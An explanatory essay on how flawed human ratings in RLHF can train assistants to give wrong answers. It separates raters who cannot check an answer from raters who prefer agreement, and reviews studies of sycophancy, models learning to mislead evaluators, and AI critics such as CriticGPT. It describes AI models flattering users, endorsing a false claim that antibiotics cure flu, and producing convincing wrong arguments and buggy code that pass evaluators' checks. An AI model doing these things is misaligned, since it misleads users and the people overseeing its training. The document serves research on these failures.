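# Remedies for raters who cannot check an answer and raters who prefer the wrong one

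## How ratings train a model, and two ways they go wrong

Feedback training is the stage of building an AI chat assistant in which developers train a language model to produce answers that people rate highly. The raters, who compare or score answers, are mostly paid workers, though some products also collect votes from their users. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the method is appealing because it suits goals that matter to users but that nobody can write down as a rule. For example, no one has a formula for a clear explanation or a tactful reply, but most people can pick the better of two.

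The method depends on raters picking the better answer, but sometimes they pick the worse one. A rater may choose a faulty answer because they cannot see the fault (a verification failure) or because they favour something other than quality, such as agreement with the person who asked (a preference bias). Either way, the training pushes the model towards the worse answer. Developers and researchers have proposed remedies for both failures, but a remedy for one may not help with the other.

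### From sampled answers to a trained model

Feedback training starts from a model that can already hold a conversation, whereas a raw language model only continues text. When Lambert gave a raw model the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it supplied the right name and then continued with unrelated dates and fragments of web pages. Developers fix this with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example questions and answers until it imitates the format.

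The model, sometimes alongside other versions of itself, then produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater compares them and chooses the better one. In some interfaces, raters also score how much better it is on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce the score to a win or loss before training on it. Lambert points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative, so a rater still picks a winner when both answers are wrong.

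Having raters score every answer the model produces during training would cost too much, so developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts which answer raters would prefer. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, the reward.

The standard way to get from wins and losses to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score r and ties the scores to choices like this:

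P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will choose A about 73 times in 100. Adding 10 to both scores would not change the prediction, because it depends only on the difference. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, in which case training raises B's score relative to A's.

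We can also work backwards from raters' choices to the difference in scores. If 60 out of 100 raters choose an answer, the difference that fits best is ln(60/40), or about 0.41, in that answer's favour, whatever their reasons for choosing it.

In the last step, the chat model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A second term in the objective keeps the model close to its starting point, because the reward only approximates what developers want and a model can learn to exploit the difference. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that, in the ideal case, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β measures how strongly training favors high scores.

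A modest tilt in the ratings can have a large effect, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the starting model gives a wrong answer 20 per cent of the time and the right one 80 per cent, and raters favour the wrong one by 60 to 40. With β at 1, the wrong answer's share rises to 27 per cent. With β at 5, it reaches about 65 per cent, a larger majority than the raters gave it. The result also depends on how often the starting model gives the wrong answer. If it did so only once in a thousand times, setting β to 5 would raise the share to less than 1 per cent.

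Real prompts have many possible answers, and a wrong answer can win most comparisons without training making it more common. Shapira and colleagues show that, under light training pressure, whether wrong answers of this kind become more or less common depends on their average log-odds of winning against right answers. If the wrong answer wins 60 per cent of the votes in each of three pairs, those pairs contribute 0.41 each. If it wins only 1 per cent in a fourth, that pair contributes −4.6, which makes the average negative, so training makes such answers less common. These results assume unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, which no developer has, so they are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

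Developers now supplement human ratings with scores from other models, called AI judges. In mathematics and programming, they can often reward a correct result directly. But answers to much of what people ask a chat assistant, including most questions about their health, can't be checked automatically. Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

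### Two raters, one wrong choice

A user with the flu might write that antibiotics kill viruses and ask which antibiotic to request from the doctor. ECDC's *Antibiotic resistance*, a series of myth-busting videos from the European Union's disease-control agency, explains that antibiotics work against bacteria and cannot kill viruses, and that flu is a viral disease.

The assistant produces two answers. The correcting answer tells the user that no antibiotic will help against flu, and that taking one needlessly risks side effects and encourages resistant bacteria. The agreeing answer compliments the user on planning ahead, names a common antibiotic, and describes in confident, well-organised prose how it will clear the virus. *When helpfulness backfires* studies real language models that behave this way, giving false medical information because they go along with the user.

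Two raters, Ana and Ben, compare the answers. Ana reads both carefully and wants to pick the accurate one, but she thinks antibiotics work against viruses, so she picks the agreeing answer. Ben knows that antibiotics do nothing for flu, but he also picks the agreeing answer because the other one seems to him cold towards someone who is ill and asked politely.

Ana's rating is a verification failure, meaning a wrong rating given because the rater could not tell that the answer was faulty. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, describe the underlying problem as a gap between what is correct and what looks correct. They distinguish the true quality of an answer, the rating that a person with limited time gives it, and the reward model's imitation of that rating. The reward model reproduces weaknesses in the ratings, and the chat model can then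 learn to exploit them.

Raters can miss errors even when they know the subject. The programmers who rated code for Wen and colleagues knew theirs, but in a pilot study they wrote an average of only 2.4 tests per program, and the tests were simple. A program that works on easy inputs but fails on hard ones would pass tests like these.

Ben's rating is an example of preference bias, meaning a wrong rating given because the rater favours a feature other than quality. Such features include agreement, confidence, length and tidy formatting. Lambert considers length and formatting easier to detect and correct in training. A liking for agreement is harder, partly because developers often don't think to cover it in the criteria they give raters.

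Sycophancy describes a model's answers rather than a rater's choice, and its definitions vary. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) uses the word broadly, for a model that seeks human approval in unwanted ways. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* defines it more narrowly, as output that affirms the user's stated belief whether or not it is correct. The researchers measured this by asking a model each question with and without a wrong belief attached, so that mistakes the model would have made anyway cancel out.

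*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) treats agreement as a fault only where the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. If a user writes that antibiotics are useless against flu, the model should simply confirm it. In what follows, sycophancy therefore means agreeing with or flattering the user where the situation calls for correction or qualification.

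Ana's ratings can make a model sycophantic as easily as Ben's can. Shapira and colleagues note that a rater may favour the answer that feels more supportive without sharing the user's belief, or may share the user's misconception and favour the answer that matches it. In their analysis, both raise the same quantity, the average tilt towards agreement, so a reward model's preference for agreement is not proof that raters like flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also find that raters' overall preference for agreement is weak and uneven across datasets.

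### An illustrative error formula

A little algebra helps to keep Ana and Ben apart. The following formula is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data:

E = k·b + (1 − k)·s

E is the probability that a rater chooses the agreeing answer, which is always wrong in this example. The rater knows the truth with probability k. A rater who knows it still chooses the agreeing answer with probability b, and one who doesn't know it does so with probability s. The first term covers Ben's mistake, and the second covers Ana's.

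Surveys give a rough idea of k. Euronews (2023) reported an EU-wide poll in which 50 per cent of respondents knew that antibiotics do not kill viruses, 39 per cent thought that they do, and 11 per cent said they did not know. In the same poll, 62 per cent correctly said that antibiotics are ineffective against colds, so the figure depends on how the question is worded. Opatowski, Fegueux and Randriamampianina (2025), in *Antibiotic Resistance*, found that two in five French adults did not know that antibiotics do not work against flu. Raters are not a random sample of Europeans. They have also just read a correcting answer, which may convince some of them, so k has to refer to what raters know when they choose.

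Still, suppose k is 0.5, everyone in the misinformed 39 per cent picks the agreeing answer, and the undecided 11 per cent toss a coin. Then s is (39 + 5.5)/50, or 0.89. If one informed rater in ten does what Ben did, b is 0.1 and E is 0.05 + 0.445, or 0.495. The votes split almost evenly, so a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to them would give the true and false answers nearly the same score. If b were 0.2, E would be 0.545 and the model would score the false answer about 0.18 higher, even though four in five informed raters chose correctly.

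The formula treats a rater as either knowing the answer or not, but many people half remember something about antibiotics and viruses, hesitate, and let the friendlier tone decide. Both failures then affect a single rating, and only the rater's choice is recorded. The term s also combines different causes. Raters with no knowledge and no leaning would split evenly, giving an s of 0.5, and anything above that could come from a false belief or from a taste for agreeable answers. Confident prose makes these two especially hard to separate, because raters may enjoy it, and an unsure rater may also take it as a sign that the writer knows the subject.

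Some ratings fit neither description. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer without holding an opinion, or make one up on the spot from cues in the question. When they removed highly inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

The remedies for verification failure aim to raise k. One is a critic, a model trained to write comments that point out faults in another model's answer. Ana could learn from its comments that flu is viral and that the recommended drug does not treat it. Search results or other evidence shown beside the two answers would let her check this herself. Expert raters, here doctors or pharmacists, would already know it.

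Other remedies target b and whatever part of s comes from taste rather than ignorance. Rating guidelines can instruct Ben to put accuracy before warmth. Written principles state what a good answer is, which gives people or AI judges a fixed standard to apply instead of their general impression. Synthetic anti-sycophancy data counters the effect of Ben's habits on the model without changing the habits themselves. It consists of generated training examples whose right answer does not depend on the opinion the user states. An agreement penalty also works without changing the rater's habits, by subtracting an amount from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false claim.

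## Telling which failure is at work

Ana and Ben both chose the agreeing answer, so a developer who sees only their votes cannot tell that Ana lacks a fact about flu and that Ben knows it but cares more about warmth. To find out, the developer has to collect the ratings again under different conditions. It could tell the raters the truth, reverse the user's stated opinion, or give the raters more time or expertise.

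### Three tests for a wrong rating

Suppose the developer gives Ana a note before she compares the answers, explaining that flu is viral and that antibiotics don't work against viruses. If she now picks the correcting answer, her earlier mistake came from ignorance. The note makes no difference to Ben, who already knew this. In the error formula, the note sets k to 1, and the remaining error rate is b, the share of informed raters who still choose the agreeing answer.

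The drop in errors only approximates the number of verification failures. The uninformed raters originally made (1 − k)s errors, but the drop equals (1 − k)(s − b). The difference comes from people who lacked the fact and would have ignored it if they had known it, as Ana may if she shares Ben's taste.

The note can also make ignorance look like a bigger problem than it was. Raters who receive it may guess that the developer cares about accuracy and set aside their own taste. A developer can check for this by asking a second group to put accuracy first, without giving them the facts. Some raters may also not believe the note.

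In the reversal test, the developer keeps both answers unchanged and edits the user's message so that the user now correctly says antibiotics don't kill viruses. The answers can't contain phrases like "you're right", which would no longer make sense after the edit. A rater who wants the user to feel supported will switch to the answer that antibiotics won't help, while a rater who believes antibiotics cure flu will pick the false answer again, even though it now contradicts the user.

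A rater may switch for reasons other than liking agreement. Someone who knows nothing about antibiotics may treat the user's opinion as a clue, especially if the user claims to be a nurse. Running the reversal on raters who have already read the note largely rules out that explanation. The test doesn't work when the rater is also the user, because the developer can edit the message but not the user's beliefs.

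Researchers have used reversals on models too. Sharma and colleagues asked five AI assistants to comment on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions, and found that the comments became more positive when the user claimed to like the text and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. *ELEPHANT*, a benchmark of socially sycophantic behaviour, includes moral conflicts presented from either side. In 48 per cent of them, models told both the person at fault and the person wronged that they were not in the wrong. Results like these show that a model is sycophantic, but they don't explain why anyone would have rewarded sycophancy.

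The last test is to give raters more time or replace them with experts. If errors fall, the original raters probably could not see the faults. But experts may differ in taste as well as knowledge. A pharmacist who corrects customers every day may have less patience with a flattering answer than Ben does. If errors do not fall, raters may prefer the wrong answer, or the fault may still be too hard to find.

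The following table applies the tests to two imaginary groups and shows the percentage of each who choose the false answer. In the misinformed group, taken from the earlier example, half know the truth, 39 per cent believe the opposite and 11 per cent are undecided. In the agreeable group everyone knows the truth, but nearly half choose the agreeing answer anyway.

| | Misinformed group | Agreeable group |
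|---|---|---|
| Original ratings | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| After reading the note | 10 | 49.5 |
| After the user's view is reversed | 44.5 | 0 |
| With more time, if half of those who lacked the fact find it | 30 | 49.5 |

The two groups voted identically at first, so a reward model trained on either would learn the same thing. But the note would fix most of the errors in the misinformed group and none in the agreeable group. Real groups contain both kinds of rater, so their results will usually fall between the columns.

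### Misconceptions that raters could not look up

The best-known experiment on raters and sycophantic answers, by Sharma and colleagues in 2023, varied the difficulty of the question instead of the rater's knowledge. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions. About half came from a podcast about health fads and from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common false answers. GPT-4 generated the rest, which the researchers examined. They sorted all 266 into eight levels of difficulty by the probability that Anthropic's model Claude 2 assigned to each being true.

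In each case, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. The researchers prepared a sycophantic reply that agreed with the user, and made it persuasive by generating 4,096 versions and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. They also prepared two truthful replies, a baseline one that corrected the user without giving details and a helpful one that explained why the user was wrong.

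The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred the sycophantic reply to the baseline truthful reply, which only corrected the user, 95 per cent of the time. It usually preferred the helpful truthful reply, which also explained the correction, to the sycophantic one, but on the hardest misconceptions it preferred the sycophantic reply 45 per cent of the time. The two figures cover different sets of misconceptions, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much an explanation helps. But agreement with the user can't account for all of the 95 per cent, because the sycophantic reply was also more polished and detailed than the bare correction. A reward model that favours detail would have preferred it whatever the user believed.

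The researchers then showed crowdworkers the sycophantic reply and the helpful truthful one, with five people judging each pair. The crowdworkers could not use the internet or other fact-checking tools. The researchers expected them to be more reliable than the users who had stated the misconceptions. They tended to choose the truthful reply, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

The effect of difficulty suggests that some of what looks like a taste for sycophancy is verification failure. If raters always knew the truth and simply liked agreement, they would have no obvious reason to like it more on hard questions. We would expect that pattern if raters knew the truth less often on hard questions. We can rewrite the error formula as E = b + (1 − k)(s − b), which rises as k falls if uninformed raters make more errors than informed ones. With b at 0.1 and s at 0.89, as before,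 lowering k from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the error rate from 18 to nearly 50 per cent without any change in raters' tastes.

The slope could have other causes. Claude 2's probabilities are only a stand-in for what people know. The sycophantic replies may have been better at the hard levels, where a false claim is easier to defend. Some of the hardest "misconceptions" may be partly true, so the raters who sided with the user would have been partly right. Sharma and colleagues called the dataset a proof of concept and recommended a larger one with more thorough fact-checking. Telling half of the crowdworkers the truth would have been a more direct test.

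They did try something like a change of instructions on the reward model, by starting each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant acknowledged the request. They then had a model prompted to be sycophantic generate 4,096 replies to each misconception, and the reward model picked the best. It picked truthful replies somewhat more often when the request was added. So it could detect more about truth than its ordinary scores reflected, which is closer to Ben's mistake than to Ana's.

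But the request closed only part of the gap. On the hardest misconceptions, the unprompted reward model picked sycophantic replies about 75 per cent of the time. A perfect judge that always preferred a truthful reply would still have picked sycophantic ones about 25 per cent of the time, because in those cases there was no truthful reply to pick. The prompted reward model still did much worse than the perfect judge, probably at least partly because it could not recognise some falsehoods.

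### Errors that rose after training

In 2024, Wen and colleagues studied a case where a taste for agreement is an unlikely explanation, because there was no user opinion to agree with. They asked people to judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF. On a question-answering task, 35 evaluators saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. On a programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write their own tests.

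After RLHF, the evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent on question answering, which is worse than chance, and from 31.3 to 45.7 per cent on programming. Evaluators approved the trained models' outputs more often, although the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. The question-answering figures come from training against a reward model built for the task. With a general reward model, trained on public votes between chatbots, the error rate rose less, from 40.8 to 48.2 per cent.

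The evaluators earned more for correct decisions, which gave them a reason to ignore other things they liked about an answer. They also put in no less effort after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on question answering both before and after, and on programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Wen and colleagues found signs in the evaluators' comments and explanations of what had fooled them. The trained model's invented evidence was more convincing, its arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often, and its faulty programs were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests.

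This all points to verification failure, but Wen and colleagues did not run the time test, so nobody knows how many of the errors an extra half-hour would have removed. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, and someone who reads 250 words a minute would get through about a fifth of that in three minutes. Wen and colleagues also note that results might differ with more or less capable evaluators.

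There is also a dispute about what caused the misleading answers. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that the model being trained on question answering was given only about the first 480 tokens of each story. By GPT-4o's assessment, that was too little to determine the right answer in 86 to 88 per cent of cases. The reward model was not given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. When asked, Wen and colleagues said the reward model's limited information was part of the design, because human judges often can't read everything either, but their paper does not mention this.

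Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings, question answering with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas the original experiment had shown no improvement. When they kept Llama 3.1 but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text accounts for most of the difference. They did not repeat the human study. On programming, they found the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions but did not rerun the training.

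Evaluators with the passage in front of them still approved more wrong answers after the model was trained, which is good evidence that a fluent, consistent argument can mislead a hurried reader. The experiment is much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such arguments, since the model had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The rerun is also a rough version of the first test, with models in place of people. Once the reward model and the model it trained had the facts, higher scores went along with more correct answers.

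### Ratings sorted by whether the user was right

Both experiments used answers that researchers had prepared or models that they had trained for the purpose. In a study published in October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta instead audited comparisons that people had already made, drawn from three datasets. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. In Chatbot Arena, visitors ask their own questions and vote between two models' answers. In Community Alignment, which is meant to capture differences in values, annotators in five countries compare four answers at a time.

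An AI grader labelled each claim that a user had made as valid, invalid, contested and so on, and scored how strongly each answer agreed with it. The main measure is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the percentage in which it was the less agreeable one. In HH-RLHF, these were 35.5 and 24.9 per cent respectively, a gap of 10.6 points. The two answers were equally agreeable in the remaining comparisons, and such ties were the most common result in all three datasets.

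| Gap in points | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The apparent mild preference for agreement in the first row is much less worrying given the second row, which shows that the gap is often largest where the user was right. In those cases, a rater who picks the more agreeable answer is doing the job properly. The last row is a better test of preference bias, and its results differ between datasets. Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured answers that supported invalid moral claims, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly disfavoured them.

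Chatbot Arena's votes can't be used to tell whether voters like flattery or sincerely think the agreeing answer is correct. The voter is usually the person who made the claim, and most people who make a moral claim believe it. Someone who writes that a sister deserved to be shouted at, and then votes for the answer that agrees, might be enjoying the support or might believe the answer is right. The reversal test is unavailable in this case. To separate the two explanations, one could show the same pairs to people who did not write the messages. Community Alignment comes closer to that arrangement, but its questions, answers and instructions also differ from Chatbot Arena's, so the contrast can't be attributed to the rater's role alone.

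The audit also doesn't control for other differences between the answers. The two answers in a Chatbot Arena comparison usually come from different models, and one may be both more agreeable and better in other ways. Sharma and colleagues had tried to account for such differences in their own analysis of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and fitted a statistical model to predict the crowdworkers' choices from all the features at once. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, but no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

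Both analyses of HH-RLHF found that crowdworkers lean towards answers that match the user, though their conclusions differ. Sharma and colleagues did not separate users who were right from users who were wrong. The audit did, and found a gap of 14.5 points for valid factual claims but only 3.4 for invalid moral ones. Much of what the earlier analysis counted as an incentive for sycophancy may have been an incentive to confirm true claims.

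Personal advice is harder to sort in this way because there is often no correct answer to compare with. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of *ELEPHANT*, examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three other preference datasets. Preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, such as suggestions in place of instructions. They were no more likely than rejected answers to accept the user's framing of the problem, or to recommend coping where the user could have changed the situation. So the raters seem to have rewarded a gentle manner more than agreement on substance. Whether that is a bias depends on the case, because gentle wording does no harm when a user needs comfort but may obscure a warning when a user needs one.

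Even accurate ratings may teach a model to agree with users whether or not they are right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that this can happen when the users in a dataset are mostly right, because raters will then mostly reward agreement for good reasons. None of the three tests would detect this, because no individual rating is wrong. The developer would have to sort the data by whether the user was right, as the audit did, and change the balance between the two groups. AI judges can also reward agreement when their rubrics emphasise values such as supportiveness.

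### Whether ratings are the source at all

All of these tests assume that a sycophantic model learned the behaviour from ratings. One way to check this is to test the model at each stage of its training. Most developers release only the finished model, but a few also publish the intermediate versions, called checkpoints, and the training data. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three such models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. They tested the raw model, then tested again after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and at the end. The preference training here learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no separate reward model.

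The tests used three benchmarks, on which higher scores mean more sycophancy. The first counts how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user argues against it. The second counts how often the model agrees with an opinion the user has stated, so a neutral model would score 50. The third, *ELEPHANT*, covers validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing in personal advice and similar conversations.

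| Benchmark and model | Raw model | After fine-tuning | After preferences | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers: SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Abandoning correct answers: OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Abandoning correct answers: Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sharing opinions: SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Sharing opinions: OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
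| Sharing opinions: Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social sycophancy: SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social sycophancy: OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social sycophancy: Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, which raised the score in four of the nine cases (by 4.2 points on average), lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. Social sycophancy rose by 27 to 35 points between the raw model and the end of fine-tuning, although raw models' answers to chat questions are not always coherent enough for a fair comparison.

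Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 were exceptions. At the preference stage, Tülu 3 became 7.2 points more likely to share the user's opinion, and OLMo 3's score rose on all three benchmarks. OLMo 3's largest increase after fine-tuning came in a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, when its score for sharing opinions rose by 11.7 points. This method normally uses automatic checks of the answer in place of raters' preferences. Yang and colleagues don't explain the increase, but it is hard to attribute to the preference data.

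They also examined the training data by finding a direction in each model's internal activity that separates agreeing from disagreeing answers, then measuring how strongly different datasets activate it. In all three models, preferred answers scored higher than rejected ones, so the preference data did favour sycophancy to some extent. But fine-tuning data scored about as high on average, and the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all fine-tuning datasets.

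This evidence is less direct than the benchmark scores. The highest-scoring texts tend to contain words such as "glad" and "pleased", so the measure may reflect cheerfulness as well as agreement. Pushing OLMo 3 further along the direction barely increased its sycophancy in open-ended answers.

Other researchers had traced sycophancy to different stages of training, and Yao, Parihar and colleagues offer a reason in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (October 2026). They tested 13 checkpoints from five model families on multiple-choice questions and found that two behaviours with different origins share the name. Every raw model already deferred to a claim in the question itself, such as "I think the answer is B". Giving up an answer when the user objects was largely absent from the raw models and appeared during later training.

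Counting changed answers causes part of the confusion. A model changes its answer only if the user's claim shifts it by more than its original answer's lead over the user's. Yao and colleagues measure both the shift and the lead in log-odds. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 60 per cent and the user's wrong answer 20 per cent. The lead is ln(60/20), or 1.1, so a claim that shifts the log-odds by 1.5 changes the answer. Another model gives them probabilities of 98 and 0.5 per cent, a lead of 5.3. A claim that shifts this model by 3 doesn't change its answer, although the shift is twice as large. Later training gave the models much larger leads, which can make them look more resistant to the user than they are.

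The larger leads gave less protection in conversation. Yao and colleagues replied to each model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The raw models mostly kept their correct answers. The finished models gave up more than half of the answers they had held loosely and between 6 and 52 per cent of those they had held most firmly. When the reply named a wrong alternative, models that had been through later training switched to it on 61 to 100 per cent of the questions they had first answered correctly.

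Yang and colleagues' raw models, by contrast, abandoned correct answers more often than the finished ones did, probably because the objections were different. Yang and colleagues used a series of increasingly forceful rebuttals, ending with citations, while Yao and colleagues' raw models held firm against a plain expression of doubt. The raw version of Llama 3.1, which is the starting point for Tülu 3, appears in both studies. It abandoned 59 per cent of its correct answers under the rebuttals, and about half when Yao and colleagues named an alternative answer.

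The studies also agree that Tülu 3 gave in less often after preference training than after fine-tuning, and that in the OLMo family the tendency to give in grew at both the preference stage and the final stage. So even if preference training is not the main source of the tendency, it can increase or reduce it, depending on the developer's data and methods.

Neither study fully rules out the ratings as a source of sycophancy, because much of the fine-tuning data came from other models. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that frontier models wrote a sizable portion of it after going through preference training themselves. If raters had rewarded a frontier model for agreeing with users, a smaller model fine-tuned on its answers could learn to do the same. Sycophancy would then appear to originate in fine-tuning, even though it came from the earlier ratings. As a preliminary check, Yang and colleagues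 scored a separate dataset of human preferences and found that it activated the sycophancy direction less than the models' own training data did. But that check does not show what the frontier models learned from their own raters.

An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers would fine-tune three copies of one raw model, each on a different set of answers to the same questions. People would write the first set, a model would write the second before its preference training, and the same model would write the third afterwards. If only the third set made a copy more sycophantic, the ratings would be the likely source. The experiment would not explain all deference, since Yao and colleagues found some in models that had not yet been fine-tuned.

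These studies also give reason to hold the raters partly responsible. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and that some forms of sycophancy grew during it. They argued that training with a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have removed it. Shapira and colleagues' analysis supports this, since the effect of a bias in the ratings depends on how often the starting model already gives the agreeing answer. A developer can run the reversal test on its own model just before the preference stage. If the model is already sycophantic, neutral ratings will not be enough, and raters will have to recognise the agreeing answers and mark them down.

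## Critiques written by AI

A note about flu would probably have changed Ana's rating, but having a pharmacist write one for every comparison would be slow and expensive. Researchers have therefore trained AI critics to comment on the answers instead. The rater reads the comments, decides which to believe, and then rates the answers.

A critique only helps if checking it is easier than finding the fault, as it often is. Ana could look up in seconds whether flu is viral, but without the critique she wouldn't have thought to.

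### An early critic for summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on summaries at OpenAI. Labelers wrote questions about stories and articles, such as a request to summarise a story's setting, and answered them in up to a paragraph. The researchers trained a model to imitate these answers, and labelers then criticised the model's answers. The researchers next trained a new model to write answers and criticisms, and to predict whether an answer had a fault and whether a criticism was helpful. A typical criticism pointed out that a summary of a story set in a video game did not mention the game.

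In the main experiment, labelers looked for as many faults as they could in a summary. Half of them also saw up to eight criticisms written by the model, which they could adopt with a click and edit. On summaries written by the model, unassisted labelers found fault with 54 per cent and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. Assisted labelers found fault with 78 per cent and gave an average rating of 4.9. Assistance had little effect on the time they took.

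To check whether the assisted labelers were simply accepting bad criticisms, the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and record what it was. Assisted labelers found the flaw 45 per cent of the time and unassisted ones 27 per cent. The people who wrote the summaries considered 71 per cent of the assisted labelers' criticisms valid, compared with 73 per cent of the unassisted labelers'. Assistance therefore helped labelers find more real flaws with little loss of accuracy, though they still missed more than half of the deliberate ones.

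The model's criticisms also left out some of the faults it could detect. The researchers compared two ways of choosing the better of two summaries, using either the model's prediction of whether each summary had a fault or a person's judgement of the model's written criticism of each. The model's predictions picked better summaries, and the gap was no smaller for larger models. A rater who sees only the criticisms therefore lacks some of the information behind the predictions.

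### How CriticGPT learned from planted bugs

OpenAI later moved from summaries to code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family that quotes parts of an answer and comments on each. In one example, a user asked for a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's program checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir", so it would also accept a file in a folder called "/safedir2". CriticGPT quoted the line and explained that someone could exploit a similar folder name.

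The simplest way to train such a critic would be to have it criticise ordinary answers and ask contractors which critique is best. McAleese and colleagues give several reasons why this works badly. Style influenced which critique the contractors preferred, they struggled to check obscure claims, and they could overlook an important bug that the critique also missed. Many ordinary answers contained no serious bug, so their critiques taught the model little. Ratings of critiques can therefore go wrong in the same two ways as ratings of answers. A contractor may be misled by a well-written critique, as Ben was by a friendly answer, or unable to tell that a critique is false, as Ana was with the answer about antibiotics.

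The researchers' solution was to have contractors insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each one as if they had caught it in a code review. The contractors could also use an existing critic, and the researchers asked them to choose bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

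The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered program. Models wrote three of them, and the fourth was the contractor's own description of the bugs. The contractor scored each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it mentioned the planted bug, whether it missed any other serious problem, whether it contained nitpicks or made-up problems, and how good it was overall. Having planted the bug, the contractor could easily tell whether a critique mentioned it.

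Planting bugs seems to have worked. Contractors agreed more often about which critique was better when they could refer to a description of a planted bug. Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse in automated tests at finding both planted and naturally occurring bugs. However, contractors tended to overrate their own bug descriptions.

The researchers then trained a reward model on the contractors' rankings and used it to train the critic, as they would for a chat model.

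They also added a search, because a critique with more comments is more likely to mention a real bug but also more likely to include a false one. The search works as follows:

1. The program makes the critic begin a critique by quoting part of the answer, and samples four versions.
2. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest.
3. It makes the critic quote another part of the answer and add a comment, sampling four continuations of each.
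4. It repeats the selection and continuation until there have been four rounds, which gives 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques.
5. It picks the critique with the highest value of reward + (length bonus × number of quoted passages).

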